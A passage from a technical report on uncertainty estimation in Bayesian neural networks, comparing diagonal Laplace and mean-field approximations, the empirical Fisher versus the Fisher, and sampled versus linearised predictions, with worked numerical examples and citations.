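Almost every example measures the sum of the two weights, so the data constrain $\theta_1 + \theta_2$ tightly and the difference between the weights only weakly. As a result, the weights have a posterior correlation of −0.98, and each has a true variance of 0.2525. The diagonal approximation keeps only the diagonal entries, both 101, and inverts them. This gives each weight a variance of 1/101, or 0.0099, which is about 25 times too small.

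### Conditional and marginal variance

The value 0.0099 is the variance $\theta_1$ would have if we knew $\theta_2$ exactly. With $\theta_2$ fixed, the loss depends on $\theta_1$ through $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 101\,\theta_1^2$ and a linear term, which describes a Gaussian with precision 101. With any number of weights, fixing all the others leaves weight $i$ with precision $P_{ii}$, so $1/P_{ii}$ is its *conditional variance*. Its *marginal variance* $\Sigma_{ii}$ also accounts for uncertainty about the other weights.

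The conditional variance can never be the larger of the two. Harvey, Pleiss and Hughes (2026), in *Occam's Razor is Only as Sharp as Your ELBO*, prove this from the standard formula for inverting a matrix in blocks:

$$\Sigma_{ii} = \frac{1}{P_{ii} - p_i^\top P_{-i}^{-1}\, p_i} .$$

Here $p_i$ holds the precision entries that link weight $i$ to the others, and $P_{-i}$ is the precision matrix without row and column $i$. Since $P_{-i}$ is positive definite, the subtracted term is never negative, so the denominator is at most $P_{ii}$. Therefore $\Sigma_{ii} \ge 1/P_{ii}$, with equality only if $p_i$ is zero. In the example, the subtracted term is 99²/101 ≈ 97.04, so the denominator is about 3.96 and $\Sigma_{ii}$ is about 0.2525.

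When $\theta_2$ goes up by 1, the best guess for $\theta_1$ goes down by 99/101, so uncertainty about $\theta_2$ adds (99/101)² × 0.2525 = 0.2426 to the variance of $\theta_1$. The diagonal approximation leaves out this contribution, so it gives a variance of 0.0099 instead of the full 0.2525.

For two weights with correlation $\rho$, the conditional variance is $1-\rho^2$ times the marginal variance. Turner, Berkes and Sahani, in *Technical Report for Biases in Variational Learning*, calculate the effect for a time series in which each hidden value is $\lambda$ times the previous one plus noise. An approximation that treats neighbouring values as independent keeps about 20 per cent of the true variance at $\lambda = 0.9$ and 0.2 per cent at $\lambda = 0.999$. Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, study a Gaussian in which every pair has the same correlation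 $\varepsilon$, and find that the fraction of variance kept falls towards $1-\varepsilon$ as the number of variables grows. At a correlation of 0.9, the limit is 10 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for a single pair.

### Opposite errors in two directions

A diagonal approximation can underestimate the variance of every weight and still overestimate the variance of some predictions. Along the unit vector in the direction (1, 1), where both weights rise together, the posterior precision is 200 and the true variance is 0.005. Along the unit vector in the direction (1, −1), where one weight rises as the other falls, the precision is 2 and the true variance is 0.5. The diagonal approximation gives a variance of 0.0099 in both directions. This is about twice the true value along (1, 1), where the data constrain the weights tightly, and about 50 times too small along (1, −1), where the data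 constrain them only weakly.

On a plot of the two weights, the true posterior is a long thin ellipse and the diagonal approximation is a circle. The circle extends past the ellipse's long sides and stops far short of its ends. If the variances along the two axes of the ellipse are $a$ and $b$, the circle's variance is $2ab/(a+b)$. (The formula that Turner and colleagues print is too small by a factor of four.) When $a$ is much smaller than $b$, this is close to $2a$, so the circle's size depends almost entirely on the narrow axis.

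How much the diagonal approximation affects predictions depends on the noise. At the input (1, 1), the total variance of a new observation is 1.01 under the exact posterior and 1.02 under the diagonal, a negligible difference. At the input (1, −1), the totals are 2.0 and 1.02, so a 95 per cent interval from the diagonal approximation would contain only about 84 per cent of outcomes.

The same pattern appears for any number of weights. Each diagonal entry of a precision matrix lies between its smallest and largest eigenvalues, so the diagonal approximation never underestimates the variance in the direction the posterior constrains most or overestimates it in the direction the posterior constrains least. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) points out that in linear regression with an isotropic prior (one with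 the same precision in every direction) and mean-zero inputs, the most constrained direction is the first principal component of the training inputs, the direction in which they vary most.

The sizes of the two errors are also linked. Odgers and colleagues prove that if you divide the diagonal's variance by the exact variance along each eigenvector of the precision matrix, the ratios average exactly one. In the example, they are 1.98 and 0.0198. Because no ratio can be negative, the diagonal can overestimate the variance in any of these directions by at most a factor of $D$, the number of weights. If it gives too little variance in most of them, it must give far too much in the few that remain. Odgers and colleagues say they have no intuitive explanation for the result, though the proof takes only a few lines.

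*Partially factorized variational inference for high-dimensional mixed models* (2023) defines an "uncertainty quantification fraction" for the worst underestimate over all directions and expresses it as an eigenvalue. For the diagonal approximation, the fraction is the smallest eigenvalue of the precision matrix after rescaling the weights so that every diagonal entry is one. It is 0.0198 in the example, and it can never be above one because the eigenvalues of the rescaled matrix average one.

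Whether the diagonal approximation is overconfident on average therefore depends on the distribution of inputs. If test inputs are equally likely to come from any direction, which is rare in real data sets, the expected variance of the output is proportional to the sum of the weights' variances. That sum is 0.505 for the exact posterior and 0.0198 for the diagonal approximation, so the approximation is heavily overconfident on such inputs.

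### Why the training set gets too much variance on average

For inputs distributed like the training set, the average error goes the other way. The proof is short. Let $C$ be any covariance matrix over the weights, so that the output at a training input $x_n$ has variance $x_n^\top C x_n$. In linear regression $G = \sum_n x_n x_n^\top / \sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The total over the training set is therefore $\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(GC)$, where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Substituting $G = P - \delta I$ gives

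$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_n^\top C\, x_n = \sigma^2\big[\mathrm{tr}(PC) - \delta\,\mathrm{tr}(C)\big].$$

For the exact posterior, $C = \Sigma$ and $P\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, so $\mathrm{tr}(P\Sigma) = D$. For the diagonal approximation, let $S$ be the diagonal matrix with entries $1/P_{ii}$. Each diagonal entry of $PS$ is $P_{ii}$ times $1/P_{ii}$, so $\mathrm{tr}(PS) = D$ as well. These terms cancel when one total is subtracted from the other:

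$$\sum_{n} x_n^\top S\, x_n - \sum_{n} x_n^\top \Sigma\, x_n = \sigma^2\delta\,\big[\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma) - \mathrm{tr}(S)\big] \;\ge\; 0 .$$

The bracket is the amount by which the diagonal approximation understates the total variance of the weights. It cannot be negative because no weight's conditional variance exceeds its marginal variance. The excess variance on the training set is therefore this shortfall multiplied by the prior precision and the noise variance. The theorem is from Odgers and colleagues, whose proof also explains the averaging of the ratios, which is the identity $\mathrm{tr}(PS) = D$ written in the eigenvectors of $P$.

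In the example, the exact total is 2 − 0.505 = 1.495 and the diagonal total is 2 − 0.0198 = 1.980. Per training example, that is 0.0148 against 0.0196, so the diagonal is about a third too high on average. At the 99 common inputs it gives 0.0198 instead of the correct 0.0100, but at (1, 0) and (0, 1) it gives 0.0099 instead of 0.2525. A diagonal approximation can therefore be too cautious on the training set as a whole and still be badly overconfident about its rarest examples.

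Harvey and colleagues prove the same theorem in a way that makes the inequality easier to see. Both totals are sums of $g/(g+\delta)$, where $g$ runs over the diagonal entries of $G$ for the diagonal approximation (here 100 and 100) and over the eigenvalues of $G$ for the exact posterior (here 199 and 1). The two lists always have the same sum, but the diagonal entries are never more unequal than the eigenvalues (the Schur–Horn theorem). Because the function flattens out as $g$ grows, the more even list gives the larger total. Here the diagonal total is 100/101 + 100/101, or 1.980, and the exact total is 199/200 + 1/2, or 1.495.

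Both papers assume an isotropic prior, but the argument also works if each weight $i$ has its own prior precision $\delta_i$. The excess then becomes $\sigma^2\sum_i \delta_i(\Sigma_{ii} - S_{ii})$, which still cannot be negative. The result therefore covers networks with different weight decay in different layers, but not priors with correlations between weights. If we swap the two matrices in the example, the prior has precision rows (100, 99) and (99, 100), and the data are the single examples (1, 0) and (0, 1). The posterior is the same as before, but the total variance on the training set is now 0.505 for the exact posterior and only 0.0198 for the diagonal. Harvey and colleagues conjecture that their proofs extend to general priors, but this is a counterexample for correlated ones.

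A more practical limit is that the theorem by Odgers and colleagues averages over the training inputs, although they describe it as applying to a test point from the training distribution. The difference is harmless when the training set is large enough to cover every direction that new inputs can take. But suppose the two odd examples were missing from the training set, leaving 99 copies of (1, 1). The diagonal would then give the training inputs an output variance of 0.020, when the exact value is 0.010, and give an input of (1, 0) a variance of 0.010, when the exact value is 0.50. If more than about 2 per cent of test inputs were of the odd kind, the diagonal's average variance on the test set would be lower than the exact average. When a network has far more weights than training examples, a new input can easily depend on a combination of weights that no training example constrained,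 even if it comes from the same distribution.

### The effect of adding weights

The overestimate can be much larger than a third. Suppose all the training inputs are multiples of (1, 1, …, 1), so the data constrain only one direction. Let the data curvature in that direction be 199 and the prior precision 1. The exact variance is then 0.005 in that direction and 1 in every other. The diagonal approximation spreads the curvature evenly over the $D$ weights, so each has precision $1 + 199/D$.

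| Number of weights | Diagonal's variance | In the direction of the data | In every other direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00995 | 2 times too large | 100 times too small |
| 32 | 0.139 | 28 times too large | 7 times too small |
| 1,024 | 0.837 | 167 times too large | 1.2 times too small |

As the number of weights grows from two to a thousand, the diagonal approximation's main failure changes from overconfidence away from the data to excess variance on the data, and the diagonal posterior becomes almost the same as the prior. Odgers and colleagues prove that the diagonal's variance approaches the prior's as the number of weights goes to infinity. This requires the total curvature to stay fixed as weights are added, as it does in the table. But in the inputs they write down, every coordinate keeps the same size as $D$ grows, so the total curvature grows too. The diagonal's variance then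 stays constant while the exact variance shrinks, so the ratio between them still grows.

Their experiments show the effect in regression with fixed basis functions, where the output is a weighted sum of bumps. They fitted $\mathrm{sinc}(x)$ with 16 bumps and with 1,024. The exact posterior made nearly identical predictions in the two cases. The diagonal posterior matched it with 16 bumps but greatly inflated the uncertainty with 1,024.

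Counting constrained directions gives a rough idea of how large this effect could be in a neural network. The exact total is $\sum \lambda/(\lambda+\delta)$ over the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of $G$, so each direction contributes less than 1 and a direction without curvature contributes nothing. With one output, $N$ examples can constrain at most $N$ directions, so the exact variance averaged over the training set is always below the noise variance $\sigma^2$. Every weight with a positive diagonal entry contributes to the diagonal's total. With ten million weights and 50,000 examples, the diagonal's average variance could approach 200 times the noise variance if every diagonal entry of $G$ were far larger than $\delta$. Even if each entry were only a hundredth of $\delta$, the average would be about twice the noise variance.

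### From linear regression to networks

The theorems in both papers concern Bayesian linear regression. A network is not linear in its weights, but the theorems carry over through linearisation. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020) argue in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* that using the GGN amounts to replacing the network with its linearised version, in which the Jacobian $J(x)$ takes the place of the input $x$. For a regression network with constant noise, each step of the proof above then still holds, provided that predictions also come from the linearised network. The "exact" posterior in the comparison becomes the Laplace posterior with the full GGN, which may itself be far from the network's true posterior.

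For a classifier, the theorem guarantees the diagonal's excess variance only for a weighted average over the training examples. The GGN weights each example by $\Lambda_n$, which for two classes is $p(1-p)$. This weight is 0.25 when the network gives even odds and 0.0099 when it is 99 per cent confident, so the doubtful example counts about 25 times as much. On a training set that the network fits almost perfectly, the theorem therefore gives little information about the variance of a typical logit.

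Neither result covers the sampled-network predictive. Odgers and colleagues give limited evidence that the effect persists outside the linear setting. They trained two networks with independent Gaussian weights on a one-dimensional sine curve, one with hidden layers of width 16 and the other with hidden layers of width 512. Both fitted the data reasonably well, but the width-512 network had substantially wider intervals. They had no exact posterior to compare against, so the experiment shows that uncertainty grew with width but not which network's uncertainty was more accurate. Measurements on image classifiers, several of which found underconfidence, are stronger evidence.

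The proof also covers posteriors that keep each layer's full GGN block but drop the interactions between layers. Inverting the blocks again gives a trace of $D$ against the precision, and each block's variances are conditional on the other layers. The total weight variance lies between those of the diagonal and full-GGN posteriors, and so does the average variance on the training set. KFAC only approximates these blocks, so the guarantee does not cover it.

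### Mean-field variational inference and the textbook claim

The common belief that diagonal posteriors are overconfident comes largely from a different method, mean-field variational inference. This method fits a Gaussian $q$ with independent weights by minimising its Kullback–Leibler divergence to the posterior $p$, which is the average of $\log(q/p)$ over draws from $q$. The divergence is large when $q$ puts probability where $p$ has almost none, so minimising it favours a narrow $q$ that stays inside the posterior.

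For a Gaussian posterior, the best mean-field fit is exactly the inverted diagonal of the precision. Once the means agree, the divergence depends on the variances $s_i$ of $q$ only through

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \big(P_{ii}\,s_i - \log s_i\big),$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives $s_i = 1/P_{ii}$. Margossian and Saul credit an earlier statement of this to Turner and Sahani (2011), in *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time series models*. A diagonal Laplace approximation is therefore the best mean-field fit to the full Laplace posterior, and every result above applies to both. For a real network the two methods differ, because variational inference averages the curvature over the whole of $q$ and can move its centre, while Laplace uses the curvature at the MAP estimate.

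Standard accounts, including textbooks by MacKay and by Bishop, illustrate the narrowness of the mean-field fit with a small circle inside a tilted ellipse. Margossian and Saul prove the general version: the fit never overestimates a variable's variance, and it has lower entropy than the target. Both results concern the distribution over weights, so they do not imply that predictions have too little variance. On a linear model's training data, the predictive variance is not too small on average.

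A good fit by the method's own objective does not guarantee accurate variances either. For a Gaussian with equal correlations, Margossian and Saul show that the divergence per variable goes to zero as the number of variables grows, while every variance stays too small by the factor $1-\varepsilon$. Harvey and colleagues add that the inflated training variance distorts hyperparameters, such as the noise level, learned from the same objective.

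Some researchers have argued that deep networks can tolerate independent weights. MacKay wrote in 1992 that the diagonal approximation was "no good" for neural networks because of the strong correlations between weights. *Liberty or Depth* (Farquhar et al., 2020) replies that the evidence for this came mostly from shallow networks, and reports that assuming independence does less harm as networks get deeper. It argues that multiplying the weight matrices of successive layers produces correlated products even when the individual weights are independent, and that three sufficiently wide layers can, under mild assumptions, represent any predictive distribution.

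This shows that some good posterior with independent weights exists, but not that inverting the diagonal of the GGN gives one. The mechanism also can't help the linearised predictive, where the output is a weighted sum of the individual weights and never multiplies two of them together. Depth may be a reason to trust a diagonal posterior trained for the full network, but it is a weak reason to trust a diagonal Laplace approximation with linearised predictions.

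### Keeping the diagonal of the covariance instead

Inverting the full precision matrix before taking the diagonal corrects each weight's marginal variance, but introduces errors elsewhere. In *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024) prove that when the true covariance is not diagonal, a diagonal approximation can match at most one of three things: the variances of the individual variables, the diagonal of the precision, or the determinant of the covariance, which measures the overall volume of the distribution. Matching the variances minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the reverse order, averaged over draws from $p$. Matching the determinant corresponds to a divergence from a family between the two Kullback–Leibler divergences.

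The table shows the three choices applied to the example. The exact variances are 0.005 along (1, 1) and 0.5 along (1, −1), and the exact average output variance on the training set is 0.015.

| What the diagonal matches | Variance per weight | Along (1, 1) | Along (1, −1) | Average on the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision entries | 0.0099 | 2 times too large | 50 times too small | 0.020 |
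| Determinant | 0.05 | 10 times too large | 10 times too small | 0.099 |
| Variances | 0.2525 | 50 times too large | 2 times too small | 0.50 |

Keeping the diagonal of the covariance gives a training-set variance about 34 times too large, because it samples $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ independently when the data require one to fall as the other rises. Of the three, the inverted precision diagonal is by far the best choice for predictions near the data and the worst for predictions that depend on the difference between the weights. It is also the only one that doesn't require the full matrix. Rescaling a single variance cannot give the right uncertainty for both kinds of prediction.

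### When the diagonal is exact

The diagonal approximation is exact when the off-diagonal entries of $G$ are zero, so that no weight can compensate for a change in another on the training data. In linear regression, this requires the input features to be orthogonal over the training set, which depends on the choice of coordinates. If the model in the example used the sum and difference of the two weights as its parameters, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$, the precision matrix would be diagonal with entries 200 and 2, and the approximation would be exact. A network's weights are a fixed set of coordinates, and nothing in training aligns them with the eigenvectors of the curvature.

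The approximation is also nearly exact when the prior dominates. Dividing the data curvature in the example by 10,000 gives true variances of 0.981 and 1.000 in the two directions and a diagonal variance of 0.990 in both. Such a posterior barely differs from the prior, so the approximation's accuracy is of little use.

More data would reduce only one of the errors. If every training example appeared ten times, the excess variance on the training set would drop from 32 per cent to about 5 per cent, because the prior would matter less and the exact posterior would constrain both directions. But the diagonal approximation's variance would still be twice too large along (1, 1), and along (1, −1) it would be 91 times too small instead of 50.

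## What changes when the empirical Fisher replaces the Fisher?

A diagonal approximation normally starts from correct diagonal entries, and its errors come from discarding everything else. Many implementations get the diagonal entries wrong as well, because they compute them from the labels in the training set instead of labels drawn from the model. The resulting matrix is the empirical Fisher:

$$\tilde F = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta \log p(y_n \mid x_n)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(y_n \mid x_n)^\top .$$

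The empirical Fisher uses the observed label $y_n$ instead of averaging over labels drawn from the model's predictions. This makes the posterior variance much too large when the network fits its training data closely, and too small when it fits the data poorly.

### Why it is popular

Training already backpropagates the loss on the observed labels, so the empirical Fisher needs no new kind of gradient. Its diagonal is the sum of the squared per-example gradients. In *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning* (2021), Immer, Bauer and colleagues calculate that the full empirical Fisher takes less computation than the exact GGN, by a factor of about the number of classes.

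Kunstner and colleagues point out that the empirical Fisher saves no computation compared with estimating the Fisher from one sampled label per example, apart from the random draw.

The name "empirical Fisher" is also confusing, because statisticians often use it for the matrix that machine-learning papers call the Fisher. The machine-learning version isn't a sample estimate of the Fisher either, because the training labels don't come from the model's predictive distribution. Kunstner and colleagues suggest calling it the non-central second moment of the gradient, meaning the average outer product of the gradient with itself. It measures how much gradients vary between examples. This may be why it helps optimisers, which can take smaller steps where mini-batch gradients are noisy, but a Laplace approximation needs the curvature instead.

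### When the two matrices agree

One argument for the empirical Fisher is that it is technically a generalised Gauss-Newton (GGN) matrix. The usual GGN treats the loss as a function of the network's outputs. Treating the loss instead as $-\log b$, where $b$ is the probability the network gives to the observed label, and dropping the second derivatives of $b$ gives exactly the empirical Fisher.

Kunstner and colleagues accept the algebra but show that the approximation loses its justification. The usual GGN is accurate for a well-fitted network because the second derivatives it discards are multiplied by small residuals. In the alternative version the multiplier is $-1/b$, which has magnitude at least 1 because $b$ is a probability, so a good fit doesn't make the discarded part small.

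Another argument is that a well-trained model's predictions approach the true distribution of labels, so observed labels and labels drawn from the model become interchangeable. van de Ven reports that Chaudhry and colleagues defended the empirical Fisher in elastic weight consolidation this way. Kunstner and colleagues reply that being near a minimum is not enough. Some setting of the weights must reproduce the true label distribution, and there must be enough data for training to find it. A very flexible network may meet the first condition, but its flexibility makes the second harder to meet. It can fit nearly every training label, and the gradients then shrink towards zero.

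Even when the empirical Fisher matches the Fisher, it may not match the Hessian, because the Fisher only approximates the Hessian. If the model is correct and the data are plentiful, the residuals average out and all three matrices agree. If the network fits every training label perfectly, the residuals are zero, so the Fisher equals the Hessian but the empirical Fisher is zero.

### Counterexamples with large samples

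Kunstner and colleagues tested the requirement that the model be correct by fitting logistic regression to 1,000 points from two Gaussian classes. Logistic regression is the correct model when the classes have the same covariance, and in that case the empirical Fisher was close to the Fisher at the minimum. When the covariances differed, the empirical Fisher had the wrong shape, and more data would not fix this. Logistic regression classified at least 85 per cent of points correctly when it was the incorrect model, compared with 73 per cent when it was the correct one, so high accuracy is poor evidence that a model is correct.

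Their linear regression examples are simple enough to work out by hand. The inputs are standard normal and the model assumes a noise variance of 1, so for a straight line with an intercept, the Fisher's average curvature per example is 1 for both the slope and the intercept.

If the true noise variance is 2, the empirical Fisher gives 2 for both. With many examples and a weak prior, this makes the slope's variance half what the Fisher gives. But noisier data make the fitted slope vary more from one data set to the next. Its true sampling variance is twice the variance from the Fisher, so the variance from the empirical Fisher is a quarter of the true value.

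If the noise variance is 1 but the true relationship contains an extra term $x^2/2$, the empirical Fisher averages 1.5 for the intercept and 3.5 for the slope. The slope is affected more because the largest residuals occur far from $x = 0$, where examples influence the slope most.

Kunstner and colleagues also used the inverse empirical Fisher to choose training steps on the Boston house-price data, and far from a minimum some steps pointed almost opposite to those from the Fisher. This matters less for a Laplace approximation because people fit it after training.

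### A prediction of 99 per cent

For a binary classifier, the error depends only on $q$, the probability the network gives to the observed label. The empirical Fisher weights the example's Jacobian by the squared gradient with respect to the logit, $(1-q)^2$, while the Fisher weights it by the average of that squared gradient over labels drawn from the model, $q(1-q)$.

| Probability of the observed label | Empirical Fisher weight | Fisher weight | Empirical Fisher divided by Fisher |
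|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1/9 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 1/99 |
| 0.01 | 0.9801 | 0.0099 | 99 |

For a correct prediction made with 99 per cent confidence, the empirical Fisher gives 1/99 of the curvature that the Fisher does, or 99 times as much if the label is wrong.

Suppose the derivative of the logit with respect to a weight is +1 or −1 on each of 10,000 training examples. The network predicts all of them correctly with 99 per cent confidence, and the prior precision is 1. The Fisher gives a posterior precision of 99 + 1 and a variance of 0.01. The empirical Fisher gives a posterior precision of 1 + 1 and a variance of 0.5, half the prior's. At 99.9 per cent confidence, the variance is 0.09 with the Fisher and 0.99 with the empirical Fisher, so the empirical Fisher posterior is almost the same as the prior.

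The error can also build up over many weights. Suppose an input has a logit of 4.6, or 99 per cent confidence, that depends on 1,000 such weights in the same way. A diagonal posterior gives the logit a variance of 10 with the Fisher and 500 with the empirical Fisher. The probit approximation then lowers the confidence to 89 per cent with the Fisher and 58 per cent with the empirical Fisher.

Whether the empirical Fisher has the right total curvature depends on the network's calibration on its training set. Suppose a network predicts 100 training examples, each with 99 per cent confidence. Their Fisher weights add up to 0.99. Their empirical Fisher weights add up to 0.99 if exactly one prediction is wrong, 0.01 if none is wrong and 4.91 if five are. At any confidence other than 50 per cent, the totals match only if the accuracy on the training set equals the confidence. A network that gets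 nearly every training label right at less than full confidence has too little empirical Fisher curvature. A network that is overconfident on its training set has too much, so its posterior variance is too small.

Even when the totals match, the empirical Fisher may assign curvature to the wrong weights. In the group with one error, the misclassified example supplies 99 per cent of the empirical Fisher's total, so the curvature is misplaced if that example's prediction depends on different weights from the other 99.

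Drawing one label per example from the model's predictions avoids the empirical Fisher's bias, but the estimate is noisy when the network is very confident. With 50,000 examples at 99.99 per cent confidence, only about five draws would disagree with the prediction. Those five would supply nearly all the curvature, so a typical error in the total would be around 45 per cent. For two-class problems, the Fisher can be computed exactly without an extra backward pass. The gradients for the two labels are multiples of each other, so multiplying the observed squared gradient by $q/(1-q)$ gives the Fisher, where $q$ is the probability the model assigns to the observed label. Using the most likely label is worse than drawing one. Kunstner and colleagues note that with squared error this makes every gradient zero, which would leave the posterior equal to the prior.

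### Squared residuals in regression

For regression with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the Fisher gives every example a weight of $1/\sigma^2$. The empirical Fisher instead uses a weight of $r_n^2/\sigma^4$, where $r_n$ is the residual, which is $r_n^2/\sigma^2$ times as large. An example that the model fits exactly therefore adds nothing to the empirical Fisher, even if it strongly constrains the parameters.

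The three-point regression from the start of the report shows this. Its MAP estimate is 0.8 and its residuals are −0.1, 0.3 and 0. The correct data curvature is 24, and the third point, which has the largest input, contributes 16 of that. Because the line passes through that point, it contributes nothing to the empirical Fisher, which gives a curvature of only 1.6. With the prior added, the variance is 0.38 instead of 0.04.

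Setting the noise variance to the mean squared training residual makes the ratio $r_n^2/\sigma^2$ average one. This removes most of the error in scale, though examples with large residuals still count too much and those with small residuals too little. This may explain why Immer and colleagues found little difference between the GGN and the empirical Fisher in regression. They used the evidence to choose the prior precision and noise level during training, computing the curvature with either the full GGN or the full empirical Fisher. On six of eight data sets, the test NLLs were within 0.07 of each other. The GGN did better on the energy-use data set (0.55 against 0.73), and the empirical Fisher did better on the yacht data set (2.43 against 5.89). All predictions came from the MAP network, so the results test the choice of hyperparameters and not the posterior variance.

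When a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, an evidence estimate based on the empirical Fisher penalises it much less than it should. The penalty for each constrained weight is half the logarithm of the ratio of its posterior precision to the prior precision. For the weight in the 99 per cent example, this is 2.3 with the Fisher and 0.35 with the empirical Fisher.

### Networks with more weights than examples

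Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) describe the same problem in optimisation in *An Improved Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*. They show that a training step multiplied by the inverse empirical Fisher reduces the loss by about the same amount on every example, however well the network already fits it. A well-fitted example has a tiny gradient, so the parameters must move far along that gradient to reduce its loss by that amount.

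In a Laplace approximation the inverse matrix is the covariance, so the same algebra gives the variance of each output. Suppose the prior is weak and no example's gradient is a linear combination of the others. In regression, the Fisher then gives every training output a variance of $\sigma^2$, while the empirical Fisher gives $\sigma^4/r_n^2$, where $r_n$ is the residual. If the residual is a tenth of the noise standard deviation, the empirical Fisher's variance is 100 times too large. When a binary classifier gives the correct class 99 per cent probability, the logit variance is 10,000 with the empirical Fisher and 101 with the Fisher. In practice the prior caps these values.

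Wu and colleagues compared training steps on 15 fine-tuning tasks, mostly for the language model T5. At most stages, empirical Fisher steps were further from the exact Fisher steps than plain gradient descent steps were. The gap tended to widen as the gradients of different examples became more unequal in size. An image classifier trained on CIFAR-100 using the empirical Fisher reached a test accuracy of 31.0 per cent, against 92.8 using the Fisher with drawn labels and 91.3 using gradient descent. These runs added a near-zero constant to the diagonal of the matrix. With a well-chosen constant, which acts like a prior precision, the empirical Fisher could beat gradient descent, but the best constant changed with the task and the stage of training.

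The correction by Wu and colleagues divides each example's outer product by the squared length of its loss gradient at the logits. This gives exactly the right matrix for regression with a noise variance of 1, but it isn't suitable for a classifier's posterior. With two softmax outputs, every example gets a weight of one half on the difference between the logits, whatever the confidence. At 99 per cent confidence the correct weight is 0.0099, so the precision would be about 50 times too large. Wu and colleagues recommend their matrix as a better approximation to the Fisher in general, but their experiments mainly test directions for training steps, where the overall scale matters much less.

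### Combined with the diagonal approximation

With the empirical Fisher, small residuals move a diagonal posterior towards the prior. This increases the diagonal's excess variance near the data but can reduce its shortage of variance elsewhere. In the two-weight regression with 101 examples, the exact variance is 0.005 along (1, 1) and 0.5 along (1, −1), and the diagonal Fisher gives 0.0099 in both directions. If every squared residual is 1/99 of the assumed noise variance, the diagonal empirical Fisher gives 0.50 in both directions. This is 100 times too large along (1, 1) and almost exactly right along (1, −1), though the match along (1, −1) is a coincidence of these numbers.

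If every squared residual is instead four times the noise variance, the diagonal empirical Fisher gives a variance of 0.0025. This is half the exact variance along (1, 1) and 1/200 of the exact variance along (1, −1). A badly fitting model can therefore be overconfident even in directions where the diagonal approximation normally overestimates the variance.

### Ranking weights

Many uses of the diagonal depend only on which weights matter more than others, so a constant error does no harm, and the empirical Fisher remains common. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* cites the warning from Kunstner and colleagues but still calls the empirical Fisher practical for continual learning. Van de Ven's comparison of elastic weight consolidation variants gives this view limited support, since observed and drawn labels did about equally well.

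*Fishers for Free?* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025) reuses the running average of squared gradients that Adam already stores. This average squares each batch's mean gradient and includes gradients from earlier weights, with a memory of about 1,000 steps at the usual setting. It performed about as well as the paper's diagonal "Fisher" baseline in merging models, pruning them and choosing which weights to train, none of which is affected by a constant factor. Scale does matter in elastic weight consolidation, where accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 75.3 per cent with rescaling and 61.5 per cent without it. The baseline, which reached 76.0 per cent, is itself the empirical Fisher, so the experiments show that one version based on observed labels can replace another. They don't test either against the true Fisher. Both 2025 studies measured task performance and did not check calibration, so their good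 results are weak support for using the same matrix as a posterior precision.

### Familiar and unfamiliar images

The most direct evidence on predictive uncertainty is Daxberger and colleagues' comparison of Laplace variants. Across different covariance structures, empirical Fisher variants were better at detecting unfamiliar images, while GGN variants tended to do better on familiar ones.

Too little curvature would produce this pattern. If the network fits its training images well, the empirical Fisher widens the posterior, which lowers the network's confidence everywhere. That helps on unfamiliar images, where the MAP network is overconfident, and hurts on familiar ones, where most of its predictions are right. The variant that did best on distorted images used the full empirical Fisher of the last layer, and its calibration on ordinary test images was slightly worse.

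The empirical Fisher variant greatly reduces confidence on unfamiliar images but barely changes how well they are detected. For networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), average confidence on unfamiliar images was 75.0 per cent for the MAP network, 67.5 for the default last-layer Laplace with a KFAC GGN, and 56.1 for the empirical Fisher variant. The AUROCs were 96.5, 96.2 and 96.4. On CIFAR-10, the empirical Fisher variant cut the MAP network's confidence by about 20 points and the default cut it by 7, again with almost no change in AUROC. The default uses KFAC while the empirical Fisher variant uses a full covariance, so the gap in confidence can't be attributed to the empirical Fisher alone.

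A uniform error in the curvature could not improve detection by itself. If every example's empirical Fisher weight were the same fraction of its Fisher weight, multiplying the prior precision by that fraction would scale the whole covariance by a constant and leave the order of the linearised output variances unchanged. Once the prior precision is tuned, any real advantage in ranking inputs therefore has to come from differences between examples, such as the extra weight on those the network fits badly.

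## Why can sampling from a Laplace posterior ruin the predictions?

A Laplace posterior can give terrible predictions even when its covariance is the exact inverse of the curvature. This happens when people average the predictions of full networks sampled from the Gaussian, because some of those networks fit the training data badly. Linearised predictions from the same Gaussian avoid most of this problem, so the same posterior can look badly underconfident or sound depending on the prediction method.

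### Slopes with the wrong sign

Immer and colleagues show the effect in their paper on local linearisation, using a classifier with two weights. Its logit is $f(x) = 5\tanh(wx+b)$. The training inputs −6, −4 and −2 have label 0, and 2, 4 and 6 have label 1. Each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1. A range of positions for the step between the classes fits the data, but a negative slope $w$ does not, because it would reverse the step. They drew 100,000 samples from the true posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate sampling method, and the samples formed a skewed cloud at positive slopes.

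A Laplace posterior is Gaussian, so it can't be skewed. The MAP estimate is $w = 0.41$ and $b = 0$, and the GGN gives the slope $w$ a standard deviation of 0.58. Zero is only 0.7 standard deviations from the centre, so 24 per cent of the Gaussian lies at negative slopes. The exact Hessian would reduce the standard deviation to 0.47, but 19 per cent of the Gaussian would still lie at negative slopes.

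Suppose one draw has $w = -0.2$ and $b = 0$. At the training input 6, the MAP network has a logit of 4.93, but the network with the drawn weights has a logit of $5\tanh(-1.2) = -4.17$ and gives the correct label a probability of 1.5 per cent. With the same draw, the linearised network gives the correct label a probability of 98.8 per cent. The MAP network's tanh is nearly flat at that input, so the derivative of the logit with respect to $w$ is only 0.83, and lowering $w$ by 0.61 lowers the linearised logit by 0.51, to 4.42.

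Averaging over the whole Gaussian gives these probabilities for class 1:

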